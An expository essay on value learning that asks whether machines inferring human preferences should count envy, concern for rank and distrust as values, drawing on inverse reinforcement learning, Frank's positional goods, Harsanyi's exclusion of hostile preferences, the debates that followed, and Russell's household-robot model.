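# Should Value Learning Treat Distrust and Concern for Rank as Values or as Errors?

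## What value learning is, and what it means to call a motive a value or an error

Value learning is the attempt to build a machine that infers what people want from evidence about them and then acts on what it has inferred. The evidence can be choices, ratings, spoken instructions or a hand that pushes a robot's arm aside. Researchers work on it because people can rarely write down what they want in a form a machine can use. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) mentions cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Nobody has a formula that scores every way of doing these tasks, though most people can demonstrate them. The survey also describes the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, in Google Maps. Engineers used data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery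 against one another, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

When someone drives to work, we can be fairly sure they want to get there. It is harder to tell what people want when they buy a house because it is larger than the neighbours', or turn down a good offer because they suspect whoever is making it. A machine that learns from such behaviour, and takes it at face value, may then help people outdo and suspect one another. Whether it should do so depends on whether concern for rank and distrust are part of what people value or are errors.

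### From choices back to wants

A learner needs a rule that links wants to behaviour, which it can then run backwards. Researchers usually describe the wants by a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each outcome. The standard rule for behaviour is that people choose better options exponentially more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it in a form that, for simple options, comes to this:

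P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every available option c′]

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks what they want. At β = 0 they choose at random. If the reward of one of two options is one point higher, the person picks that option 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3.

The learner works backwards using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and raises or lowers it according to how well that candidate predicts the observed choices. Suppose a diner prefers either a vegetarian café or a donut shop by one point, and the learner begins with even odds. It then observes two lunches at the donut shop and one at the café. With β at 1, it becomes 73 percent confident that she prefers the donut shop.

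Jeon and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to demonstrations, to rewards and punishments, and even to switching a robot off, which they read as choosing to stop it over letting it carry on. The arithmetic also underlies much of the training of chatbots, where people say which of two answers is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that, for choices between two options, it is the same as the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952.

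Economists call the formula the multinomial logit and interpret its randomness differently. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything they care about. An early Bayesian method in machine learning treats the same randomness as failure to optimise. For a single choice, the data fit both interpretations equally well. An odd choice could therefore be a mistake or a sign of a want that the observer left out, even when envy and suspicion are not involved.

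### Reward, planner and belief

The diner is Alice, an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). She takes the shortest path to the vegetarian café but turns in at a donut shop near the end. A taste for donuts alone cannot explain her route, since an identical branch of the shop was closer to where she started. A steady preference for the café cannot explain it either.

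The way Alice plans explains her choice. She prefers the café, but she gives disproportionate weight to immediate rewards. Someone like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Alice doesn't foresee this effect in herself, so she chooses a route that takes her past the donuts. In value learning, the planner is the process, sound or faulty, by which a person turns wants and beliefs into actions. Alice's reward function favours the café, but she ends up with donuts because her planner is faulty.

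A second diner, Beth, takes a long detour that could come from different wants, depending on what she believes. Perhaps she knows her weakness for donuts and is keeping away from them, or perhaps she wanted noodles and has not heard that the noodle shop is closed.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers reward, planner and belief together. For a diner who ate donuts on two occasions out of three, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A learner that allows only for random noise infers that she preferred donuts. The 0.59 is only slightly above even, though it rises if one assumes in advance that very noisy behaviour is unlikely. Human judges reason in much the same way. After seeing earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, 120 people gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

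Most inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from observed behaviour, assumes that people act optimally, apart from some noise, given how the world really works, according to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). That assumption rules out false beliefs, and distrust is often a matter of belief. If a customer doesn't buy because they wrongly expect the seller to cheat, such a method will infer that they don't want the goods.

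More data of the same kind may not help. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as the idea that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on how to tell whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

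### Goods whose worth depends on what others have

Economists discuss rank mostly through the idea of a positional good. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without clearly defining it, and later writers have understood it differently. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so, such as Old Master paintings, leadership jobs and access to the seashore. Schneider (2007) ties Hirsch's meaning more closely to status, so that part of the pleasure of a positional good is that only a minority can have it. Robert Frank, the economist who has done most with the term, uses it for goods whose worth to the owner depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind.

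In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank uses two imaginary choices to explain the difference between positional and other goods. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. He reports that most people choose the smaller house, which is larger than everyone else's. The second is between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one. Most people choose the four weeks, so houses are positional and holidays much less so.

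The two senses overlap at the top of any ranking, because only one house can be the best in town. Elsewhere they differ, since people who care nothing for status will still bid against each other for a stretch of beach when nobody can make more of it. Tyssedal considers it one of Hirsch's central insights that fixed supply is enough to start a wasteful race. A learner that sees people competing hard for something therefore does not yet have evidence that they care about rank.

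Comparison can also occur without rivalry. In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004), Frank observes that a 60-degree day counts as cold in Havana in November and mild in Helsinki in March. People judge houses and cars by local standards in the same way, often without thinking about beating anyone.

Whatever the motive, one person's purchase can change the standard for everyone else. Frank calls this a positional externality and gives the example of a job interview. If some candidates wear expensive tailored suits, the others make a worse impression in the clothes they already own. Each candidate has reason to spend more, but once they all have, each has the same chance of getting the job as at the start. A shopping assistant that did what each candidate wanted would leave the group poorer.

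### What may lie behind an act done for rank

A family might strain its budget to buy a house as large as its neighbours' for several reasons. Rank may matter to them only as a means to something else. Frank points out that in the United States school quality tracks local house prices, so parents who want an average school have to buy roughly the average house, even if they care little how it compares. Or they may value rank for its own sake, in which case they would still pay for the extra rooms if every school were equally good. They may also have bought the house out of habit, or because they overestimated how much they would enjoy it.

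*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) contains a model that suits this last kind of buyer. The person acts on a running estimate of their own reward function, and the average gap between the estimate and the truth shrinks towards zero with experience, so their early choices are weaker evidence of what they value than their later ones. The assumption that the gap shrinks fits buying lunch better than buying a house, because someone who buys two or three houses in a lifetime, and never lives in the ones they turned down, has little chance to correct the estimate.

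Something people want as a means can also become an end. Frank suggests that natural selection favoured people with a strong concern for relative resources, because in a famine those who had more than their neighbours got to eat. If so, people now want rank even when it isn't useful, because it was useful to their ancestors. That history does not make the wish an error. Parents' love for their children presumably has an equally practical origin, and few people would tell a value learner to ignore it.

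### What may lie behind a distrustful act

Distrust divides in a similar way. A builder offers to do a job for $250 less than his rivals if the homeowner pays $1,000 in advance, and the homeowner refuses. If the homeowner cares only about how much money he would save or lose on average, his refusal shows that he thinks the chance the builder will do the work is below 80 percent, where the expected saving equals the expected loss.

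But he may refuse even if he thinks the builder is 90 percent reliable. He may dislike risk. If losing a dollar matters to him more than 2.25 times as much as gaining one, the deal is a bad one for him, and it would be equally bad if the danger came from a storm. Or he may be betrayal averse, which means he minds a loss more when a person causes it than when chance does. In that case he will refuse if the thought of the builder pocketing his money is at least as bad to him as losing another $1,250, though he would accept the same odds if the danger came from the weather.

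The learner observes the same refusal in every case. It can infer a person's beliefs from behaviour when the person's goal is already known, and Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which that condition plausibly holds. Because a server wants to win the game, the researchers could treat the reward as known and estimate what servers believed about their chances. They attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Nobody can specify the homeowner's reward in advance, because how much he minds betrayal is one of the unknowns.

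His belief may also be correct. If half the builders in town take deposits and disappear, he has made no mistake and is looking after his savings.

### Four verdicts

Once a learner has some idea of the source, it can treat the motive in one of four ways:

- as a value that counts, to serve like any other want;
- as a means to some other value, so that the learner should serve the school or the savings directly where it can;
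- as a mistake of belief or planning, so that the learner should look for what the person would choose without it;
- as a real value that should nevertheless get little or no weight.

In the 2004 lecture, Frank makes a case for counting concern for rank as a value. If most people say they would accept a lower income to earn more than others, he argues, then economists who believe in consumer sovereignty should not declare that the higher income is best for everyone. His remarks on schools support treating rank as a means. The two arguments are compatible, since a person can make a single purchase for both reasons.

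The word "error" causes trouble because people use it both for mistakes and for values they think should not count. Whether the builder cheats his customers and whether the bigger house made the family happier are questions of fact. But someone can wish to see the neighbours fall behind while having accurate beliefs, planning faultlessly and approving of the wish on reflection, so whether that wish deserves any weight is a moral question.

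A recent method for training chatbots shows how easily the distinction could be lost. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) lower β for each comparison in which a language model detects a probable cognitive bias, which reduces the comparison's effect on the reward function. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which most people think a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible regardless of what anyone wants. They left examples of stereotyping out of one of their two datasets because they considered it a social bias, not a cognitive one.

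The formula would have worked on those examples too. A developer could lower β for every choice that seems to come from envy, and the learner would then treat a settled wish as a random slip. If the wish is real, the developer has misdescribed the person for a moral reason. It would be more honest to learn the wish at full strength and openly discount it when deciding what to do, an approach some writers call laundering preferences. The reward function alone doesn't show which wishes should be discounted. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that learned rewards generally have no explicit link to particular human values. A high score for "bigger than next door" is the same whether pride, schooling or spite produced it.

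Mistaking the source of a motive can also lead to a wrong moral judgement. Frank considers whether many economists ignore positional concerns for the same reason they would ignore the preferences of sadists. He agrees that society has an interest in discouraging envy, but he doesn't think this justifies ignoring positional concerns. He thinks competition for position comes less from envy than from the many rewards that depend on rank, and that parents who want a decent school are not comparable to sadists. Where the motive is envy or spite, expected utility theory can't settle how much weight it deserves because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Anyone who wants to give a preference less weight needs a reason from outside the theory.

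## Harsanyi's rule that hostile preferences should not count

The economist John Harsanyi proposed such a reason in 1977, in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982). As a utilitarian, Harsanyi judged moral rules by how far they satisfy people's preferences overall. He thought the final test of what is good for someone is what that person wants, and he rejected theories that used pleasure or refined states of mind as the test instead. Yet he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the total, however strongly people felt them.

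Harsanyi wrote the rule for people working out what they owe one another, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has since used it in thinking about machines. Most of the argument about the rule concerns which preferences it should exclude. Distrust and concern for rank are both borderline cases.

### Correcting a preference and excluding it

Harsanyi adjusted people's preferences twice before adding them up. He first replaced their manifest preferences, which their behaviour reveals, with their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, which calls these informed preferences, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants a medicine that would not help him. Ron's informed preference is for the medicine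 that works.

Harsanyi excludes hostile preferences after this correction and for a different purpose. He accepts that they may well be true preferences in his sense.

Harsanyi excluded hostile preferences because he held that utilitarians help other people out of general goodwill. Goodwill towards someone gives us a reason to help him get what he wants, but Harsanyi argued that no amount of it can oblige us to help him hurt somebody else out of sadism or malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, though the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered.

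Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill is persuasive when satisfying a preference means hurting someone, but weaker when the harm has already happened. Suppose a storm takes the roof off a man's house, and a neighbour who hates him would enjoy hearing about it. Telling the neighbour does no further damage. J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as holding the opposite view, would have counted the enjoyment. Chang reports in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) that Smart thought no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because sadists, in the world we know, invariably do harm. The appeal to goodwill doesn't show that Smart would be wrong to count the neighbour's enjoyment.

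Harsanyi also conceded that he lacked a general test for which preferences to exclude. The philosopher Leonard Nelson had wanted to disregard all illegitimate interests but never gave a clear criterion for them, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

### What goes wrong if everything counts

A case from Amartya Sen shows why someone who cares about welfare might still want a rule like this. In one version, a government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, and the torturer enjoys it. Sen stipulates that each person ends up exactly as well off in either version. Under welfarism, the view that only the amounts of individual welfare matter, the two versions are therefore equally good.

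The utilitarian R. M. Hare dismissed cases like these as unrealistic, because no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was intense enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that the desires need not be intense if enough people have them. Suppose each member of a majority gains one unit of welfare from expelling a minority, and each person expelled loses 1,000. Expulsion then increases total welfare if the majority is more than 1,000 times as large as the minority. Giving the majority's hostility only a hundredth of its weight only raises the threshold to 100,000 to one. Chang therefore thinks that such hostility must be excluded completely. His point matters for any machine that serves hundreds of millions of people, because at that scale very small satisfactions add up to large totals.

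### Dworkin's wider exclusion

One response is to give the victims of hostile preferences rights that override total utility. In *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995), Robert Goodin calls this retreat from utility to rights premature. He argues that we should first see whether we can launder the dirty preferences, and he proposes an input filter that removes certain classes of preference before adding up the rest. Applying this filter requires knowing why people want what they want, and Goodin complains that theorists usually work with only a ranking of outcomes.

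The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested filtering preferences by whether they are personal or external. A personal preference concerns a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while an external preference concerns what other people should get. Dworkin's example is a state law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. He may well have both motives.

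Dworkin thought that utilitarians should count only personal preferences, because also counting preferences about what other people get is a form of double counting. Suppose a black applicant and a white applicant want the last open place equally, and a hundred people who will never apply want the white applicant to have it. If those hundred preferences decide the matter, the black applicant loses because of what other people think of him, although his claim to the place is just as strong.

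H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. The hundred bystanders, for example, care about something that the sum would ignore. As Chang observes, leaving these preferences out avoids double counting only if we have already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

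The argument behind the phrase is that utilitarianism rests on weighing everyone's preferences equally. A Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian who helped him would be using equal weighing to give Jews' preferences less weight. Chang finds this awkward but not strictly contradictory, since we can think a political theory false and still care whether its believers are satisfied. The utilitarian becomes a kind of pollster, who makes some people worse off because a view he considers false is popular.

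Dworkin's argument also covers a different set of preferences from Harsanyi's. It would exclude the political convictions of followers of John Rawls, whose theory of justice is egalitarian but not utilitarian. It doesn't apply to a white man who wishes black people well but takes more pleasure in the success of other white people, because he isn't asserting a theory. Chang excludes this man's partiality anyway, as incompatible with equal concern for everyone. In 1977 Harsanyi allowed people to give extra weight to their family and friends, but his later paper goes as far as Dworkin and excludes all external preferences from social utility.

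*Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) objects that this filter would exclude a lot, because most of what people enjoy involves other people. If an external preference is any preference about others, the filter removes love for one's children and the pleasure of conversation along with sadism. It also removes the disapproval that deters people from behaving badly. Anyone who wants to exclude only the nasty preferences has to say who chooses them and by what criterion, and Harsanyi said he lacked such a criterion.

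### The Pareto objection

Kaplow and Shavell would count every preference. They expect that a sadist's victims will normally lose more than he gains, so that he seldom gets his way, but their main argument is about consistency. It rests on the Pareto principle, which in its weak form holds that if every person prefers one state of affairs to another, then it is the better of the two. (In the strong form, it is enough that one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.)

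An example from Sen shows how a filter can violate the principle. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, a prude who would rather not read it and a lewd man who would like to. If only personal preferences count, the lewd man should have the book. But the prude is so distressed by the thought of the lewd man enjoying it that he would rather read it himself, and the lewd man would enjoy the prude's discomfort so much that he would rather give it up. Both prefer that the prude read the book, but under the filter it goes to the lewd man.

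Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, generalise the result. Their 2000 paper sketches the proof in plain steps:

1. Take any theory that gives weight to something besides welfare. There must be two outcomes, Fair and Unfair, in which everyone is equally well off and which the theory nevertheless ranks differently, with Fair on top.
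2. Improve Unfair very slightly, by a penny for each person, and call the result Unfair-II.
3. If the theory gives fairness any real weight, a penny each will not reverse the ranking, so Fair still comes out above Unfair-II.
4. Everyone is better off in Unfair-II, so the theory has ranked the outcome that is worse for everyone above the one that is better.

Harsanyi's rule fits the pattern. For example, Fair could be a society where people get their satisfaction from music, and Unfair could be a society where people get exactly as much satisfaction from gloating over one another.

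Chang answers by letting people waive the protection the filter gives them. He adapts a solution by Allan Gibbard, in which the prude and the lewd man have rights over their own reading and may trade them. The Pareto principle prevails if both want the trade, and the filter stands if either objects. Sen complained that this always puts people's meddling in others' affairs ahead of their own affairs. Chang replies that it does so only when the meddler himself cares more about meddling than about his own affairs.

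Kaplow and Shavell reject this repair because of two consequences. First, a saving of a billionth of a cent per person would outweigh any amount of unfairness if everyone received it. Second, the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody will choose. If the lewd man can't have the book, Chang's theory supports the prude's right to leave it unread. If the lewd man can have it, the prude would rather read it himself, so the theory ranks the prude's reading it above nobody's reading it. Kaplow and Shavell call this absurd. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, accepts both consequences, arguing that the tiny saving wins only because everyone has agreed to it, and that whether a person waives a right naturally depends on what will happen otherwise.

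Chang has the stronger argument about hostile preferences. Kaplow and Shavell's proof concerns outcomes that everybody prefers, including the people whom the filter protects. The expelled minority and the rejected applicant do not prefer being expelled or rejected, and the Pareto principle does not settle cases where a victim objects. Kaplow and Shavell can extend their conclusion to those cases only by using the consistency conditions that Chang rejects.

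### Counting hostile satisfaction when nobody loses by it

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne had already looked for a position between giving hostile preferences full weight and giving them none. In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare* (Vallentyne, 1991), he gives each person two scores: full welfare, which includes all of the person's satisfaction, and reconstructed welfare, which leaves out satisfaction from suspect sources such as malice, envy or meddling.

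In his example, Robert chooses whether to play disco or opera. Maria likes disco and dislikes opera. Robert enjoys both equally as music, but he also enjoys making Maria listen to something she dislikes. In the second of two cases, Maria also has a suspect wish. She wants Robert to listen to opera, and she cares about this more than about which music she hears herself.

| Case | Music | Robert, full | Maria, full | Total, full | Total, reconstructed |
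|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | Opera | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 2 | Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | Opera | 120 | 70 | 190 | 60 |

Counting full welfare alone would rank disco and opera equally in the first case, although opera leaves Maria with nothing. If we ignored suspect welfare, we would have to choose disco in the second case, although both people prefer opera. Vallentyne proposes a condition called No Worsening. We first find the options that would be right if only reconstructed welfare counted. We then rule out any option that leaves somebody with less full welfare than every one of those options would. This rules out opera in the first case, because Maria's full welfare would fall from 60 to 0. In the second case nobody's would fall, so opera remains available, and it is the right choice because it gives the most full welfare.

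Vallentyne discounts suspect welfare by not letting it justify a loss to anyone, however many people enjoy it, rather than by multiplying it by a fraction. The size of the majority that troubled Chang therefore makes no difference. Suspect welfare can still count when no one loses by it, so Vallentyne's view gives the man who would enjoy hearing about his neighbour's roof some claim to be told, whereas Harsanyi's gives him none.

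The condition has weaknesses. Like Chang's theory, it makes the verdict depend on which options are available, since the benchmark is the one with the highest reconstructed welfare. Vallentyne also assumes there is one correct way to subtract the malice from a person's welfare, and he admits that the suspect parts may not be cleanly separable from the rest.

### Wanting to be ahead and wanting others to fall

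Hostile preferences can be hard to subtract from a concern for rank. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* defines antisocial preferences by a willingness to make others worse off even when doing so also makes oneself worse off. A runner can want to win a race without having such preferences. She has no reason to hope that someone already behind her trips, and she could be delighted if every runner set a personal best, as long as she came first. A runner who wants the others to fail would be glad to see one of them trip and sorry to see them run well.

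Someone who wants to come first wants an outcome that requires others to lose, even if she takes no pleasure in their losing. The desire for rank is closer to hostility when people care about the size of their lead. If a man wants to earn as much more than his brother-in-law as he can, a $1,000 cut in the brother-in-law's pay widens the gap as much as a $1,000 raise in his own. He may welcome the cut without bearing any ill will, but a learner couldn't tell from his satisfaction whether he bore any.

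Harsanyi's 1977 list of hostile preferences does not include ambition or pride. In his later paper, he lists social status, money and other people's love among the things people want in the outside world, and does not suggest that wanting them is hostile. Like Frank, he noticed that a means can become an end, as when an engineering student comes to love the mathematics he learned for his calculations. This often enriches a life, but it can also make status seeking so central that it displaces activities the person would value more if well informed. Harsanyi would correct such a preference rather than exclude it.

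Dworkin's distinction is harder to apply. The wish for a larger kitchen is personal, while the wish that the neighbours had a smaller one is external. The wish to have the largest kitchen in the street could be either, depending on whether being first is one of the goods a person can enjoy. Chang notes that Dworkin never specified what counts as a good. If the term is broad enough, any external preference can pass as a personal one. Chang therefore suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps only sensory or physical experiences. On that reading, concern for rank would be excluded from the sum even when it involves no ill will.

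Excluding envy while counting pride creates a further difficulty. Suppose a woman gives up 5 units of welfare to build an extension and gains 2 in comfort and 4 in the pleasure of having the biggest house. Her neighbour, who had the biggest house until then, loses 4 in displeasure at being overtaken. The extension lowers total welfare by 3. If the neighbour's displeasure is envy and doesn't count, the total rises by 1. If neither the pride nor the envy counts, it again falls by 3. A learner that followed Harsanyi's list exactly would therefore encourage people to compete for rank by ignoring one side's losses. Economists who model taxation by governments that reject envy have to make the same choice about pride. It is more defensible for a learner to treat the pleasure of overtaking and the pain of being overtaken alike, whether it counts both or neither.

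Falling behind still causes practical losses. Frank's job candidates lose work when others dress better, and no version of the rule excludes their wish for a job.

### Suspicion of conduct and contempt for a group

The homeowner who won't pay the builder in advance because he expects to lose his money has a personal preference in Dworkin's sense. He wishes the builder no harm, so Harsanyi's rule doesn't exclude his preference. If the builder is honest, the refusal is a manifest preference that rests on a false belief, and Harsanyi would correct it. If the homeowner is betrayal averse, he cares about how others treat him, which isn't malice either.

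Now suppose the homeowner refuses because he despises the builder's ethnic group. Proof that the builder has never let a customer down would not change his mind, as it would if he were only suspicious. Under Harsanyi's rule, the part of the refusal that comes from ill will doesn't count, so an assistant would have no obligation to screen out builders from that group for him. Chang would count moral and political feelings where they shape a person's own life, such as a wish not to encounter pornography, and exclude them where they would govern other people's lives. His version gives a less certain answer here, because hiring a builder is part of the homeowner's own life but also affects the builder's livelihood.

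Many cases fall between the two. Harsanyi describes someone who had a bad teacher and years later resents a stranger with a similar accent. Psychologists call this stimulus generalisation, when a response learned in one situation spreads to others that resemble it. A customer cheated by one builder may come to distrust everyone who sounds like that builder. He may think he is being prudent, and he may never learn where the attitude came from. Harsanyi says it makes no sense to extend resentment in this way, so he has two grounds for setting it aside, that it is misplaced and that it is hostile.

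If the builder did cheat the customer, the customer's caution is well founded and should count, but Harsanyi's rule excludes his wish to see the builder ruined. A wish to see the builder punished so that he stops cheating people is harder to classify, because Harsanyi listed resentment without qualification. Kaplow and Shavell's point that disapproval can be useful suggests that the list is too broad here.

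### Whether the holder is mistaken

For Harsanyi, excluding a preference doesn't imply that its holder has made a mistake. If hostility were always an error, his first correction, which removes errors, would be enough, and he wouldn't need a second. We refuse to help an envious person satisfy their envy because doing so would hurt someone else.

Contempt complicates this, because it often includes a judgement. Some legal scholars whom Chang discusses regard racial bias as resting on a false belief that certain people are worth less than others. If there are truths about moral worth, the contemptuous homeowner is wrong about one of them. But his mistake differs in kind from Ron's mistake about his medicine. Ron would change his mind if he learned the medical facts, whereas no record of the builder's work would settle a disagreement about the builder's moral worth. A learner that treated contempt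 as a factual error would often wrongly predict that better information will cure it.

Kaplow and Shavell point out that if hostile preferences are ignored altogether, a sadist appears worse off than he is, because his favourite pleasure doesn't count. A government that favours those who are worse off might then give him extra money, some of which he could spend on sadism. A learner might avoid this by using both of Vallentyne's scores. It could use full welfare to judge how well someone is doing and to predict what he will do, and the reconstructed score when deciding whose wishes may justify a loss to anyone else.

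## Russell's household robot and two owners who envy each other

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell applies Harsanyi's rule to an imaginary household robot, Robbie, whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. Robbie starts out unsure what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. When Robbie has two owners, Alice and Bob, it also has to decide what to do if one wants the other to have less.

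### Adding up what two people want

Russell divides a person's utility into two parts. The first is intrinsic well-being, which covers warmth, food, safety and whatever else is good for someone regardless of how others are doing. The second is concern for other people's well-being. If wA and wB stand for Alice's and Bob's well-being, and C for how much Alice cares about Bob, her utility is

U_A = wA + C · wB

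At C = 0.5, Alice would give up one unit of her own well-being if Bob gained more than two. Bob's utility has the same form, and Robbie tries to maximize the sum of their utilities.

This sum favours the owner who cares less about the other. Suppose Bob's caring factor is 0.5 and Alice's is 0. A unit of well-being for Alice adds 1.5 to the sum, because Bob enjoys it too, while a unit for Bob adds only 1. Robbie will therefore tend to leave Bob, the kinder owner, with less. Russell accepts this because Bob, as modelled, is content and would resist having anything transferred back to him. He suggests that the result seems less strange if Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. If Bob resented the arrangement, the formula would need an added term for resentment.

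### Why envy and pride work like malice

C can also be negative, so that Alice gains from Bob's losses even when her own well-being stays the same. Russell calls this negative altruism. He thinks it comes less from sadism and malice than from envy (unhappiness at having less than someone else) and what he calls pride (happiness at having more). The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

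In Russell's formula, envy and pride are both reactions to the gap between Alice and Bob. With E for the strength of her envy and P for the strength of her pride,

U_A = wA + C · wB − E · (wB − wA) + P · (wA − wB)

Alice's own well-being appears three times, once for itself, once in the envy term and once in the pride term. Bob's appears with a plus sign where she cares about him and with a minus sign in the other two places. Collecting the terms gives

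U_A = (1 + E + P) · wA + (C − E − P) · wB

Envy and pride therefore reduce the weight Alice puts on Bob's well-being, just as malice would. If together they exceed C, that weight is negative. At C = 0.1, E = 0.3 and P = 0.2, her weight on her own well-being is 1.5 and her weight on Bob's is −0.4, so she would give up one unit of her own well-being to reduce Bob's by four. Even if she has no wish to be cruel, a robot that served her faithfully would have a reason to harm him.

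### What changes if the robot ignores them

Russell suggests that Robbie give little or no weight to pride and envy, citing Harsanyi's argument from goodwill. He says designers could reasonably build in this bias, if they do so cautiously. His slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019), more bluntly list sadism, pride and envy as preferences to "zero out". He would also discount revenge. He grants that it helps keep people in line, but thinks deterrence and prevention would work equally well.

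Russell's proposal, like Harsanyi's, doesn't correct mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites David Hume's view that someone can be fully informed, reason soundly and still have any aim, including harming others.

Suppose Alice cares about Bob quite a lot (C = 0.5), but also feels envy (E = 0.3) and pride (P = 0.2) toward him. The weight on Bob's well-being is then zero. Her utility is 1.5 · wA, so she ranks outcomes as a completely selfish person would. If Robbie ignores her envy and pride, her utility becomes wA + 0.5 · wB, and she counts as caring again. This matters if Robbie has to choose between an outcome that gives Alice 2 units and Bob none, and one that gives Alice 1.5 and Bob 1.2. Alice's utility is higher for the first outcome if Robbie counts her envy and pride, and higher for the second if he ignores them.

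| What counts in Alice's utility | Alice 2, Bob 0 | Alice 1.5, Bob 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Everything except envy and pride | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Robbie would be overruling a choice Alice would really make, on the strength of a concern for Bob that never shows in her behaviour.

If Robbie serves both owners and Bob has the same three coefficients as Alice, the two outcomes have total scores of 3.0 and 4.05 whether or not Robbie counts envy and pride. In this formula, Alice's envy and pride lower the weight on Bob's well-being, and Bob's own envy and pride raise it by the same amount.

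Envy and pride don't cancel out if only one owner feels them. Suppose both owners have a caring factor of 0.5, but only Alice feels envy and pride, at the same strengths as before. Robbie would then give Alice's well-being a weight of 2 and Bob's a weight of 1, so it would spend a free afternoon on something worth 2 units to her rather than something worth 3 units to him. Without envy and pride, both weights would be 1.5 and Bob would get the afternoon. An owner who noticed this would have a reason to exaggerate her envy. This is a good argument for Russell's proposal, and it doesn't require Robbie to judge whether envy is wicked.

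### Telling envy from weak caring

Russell has two doubts about the proposal. The first is that an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him is hard to distinguish from an Alice who cares only a little and has no envy. In the example above, the envious Alice behaves exactly like someone with no feelings about Bob. A robot that saw only her choices could not know whether she cared about him.

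He describes the formula as somewhat oversimplified, and one might hope that a more realistic version would help. Suppose Alice feels envy only when she is behind and pride only when she is ahead. Her utility is then

- when she is behind: (1 + E) · wA + (C − E) · wB
- when she is ahead: (1 + P) · wA + (C − P) · wB

From the trades Alice accepts, Robbie can learn how much a unit of Bob's well-being is worth to her, in units of her own. That value is (C − E)/(1 + E) when she is worse off than Bob and (C − P)/(1 + P) when she is better off. Robbie can observe only these two ratios, so people with different values of C, E and P can look the same to him.

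| | C | E | P | Ratio when behind | Ratio when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Alice | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.154 | 0.25 |
| Second Alice | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.25 |

The two women would make the same choice every time. But if Robbie ignores envy and pride, the outcome that gives Bob 1.2 units scores higher for the first Alice, by 2.1 to 2.0, and the one that gives him nothing scores higher for the second, by 2.0 to 1.8. Robbie can't follow Russell's proposal without knowing which Alice it works for. Her choices do show that C, how much she cares about Bob, must be at least 0.25, the larger of the two ratios, if envy and pride can't be negative. They set no upper limit, because extra envy and pride could offset any amount of extra caring. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns a much more general form of the same difficulty.

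The more realistic version also changes the case where both owners are alike. Each unit of difference between them now leaves the one behind worse off by E and the one ahead better off by P. If envy is stronger than pride, a robot that counts both feelings has a mild reason to keep its owners level, which it loses if it ignores them.

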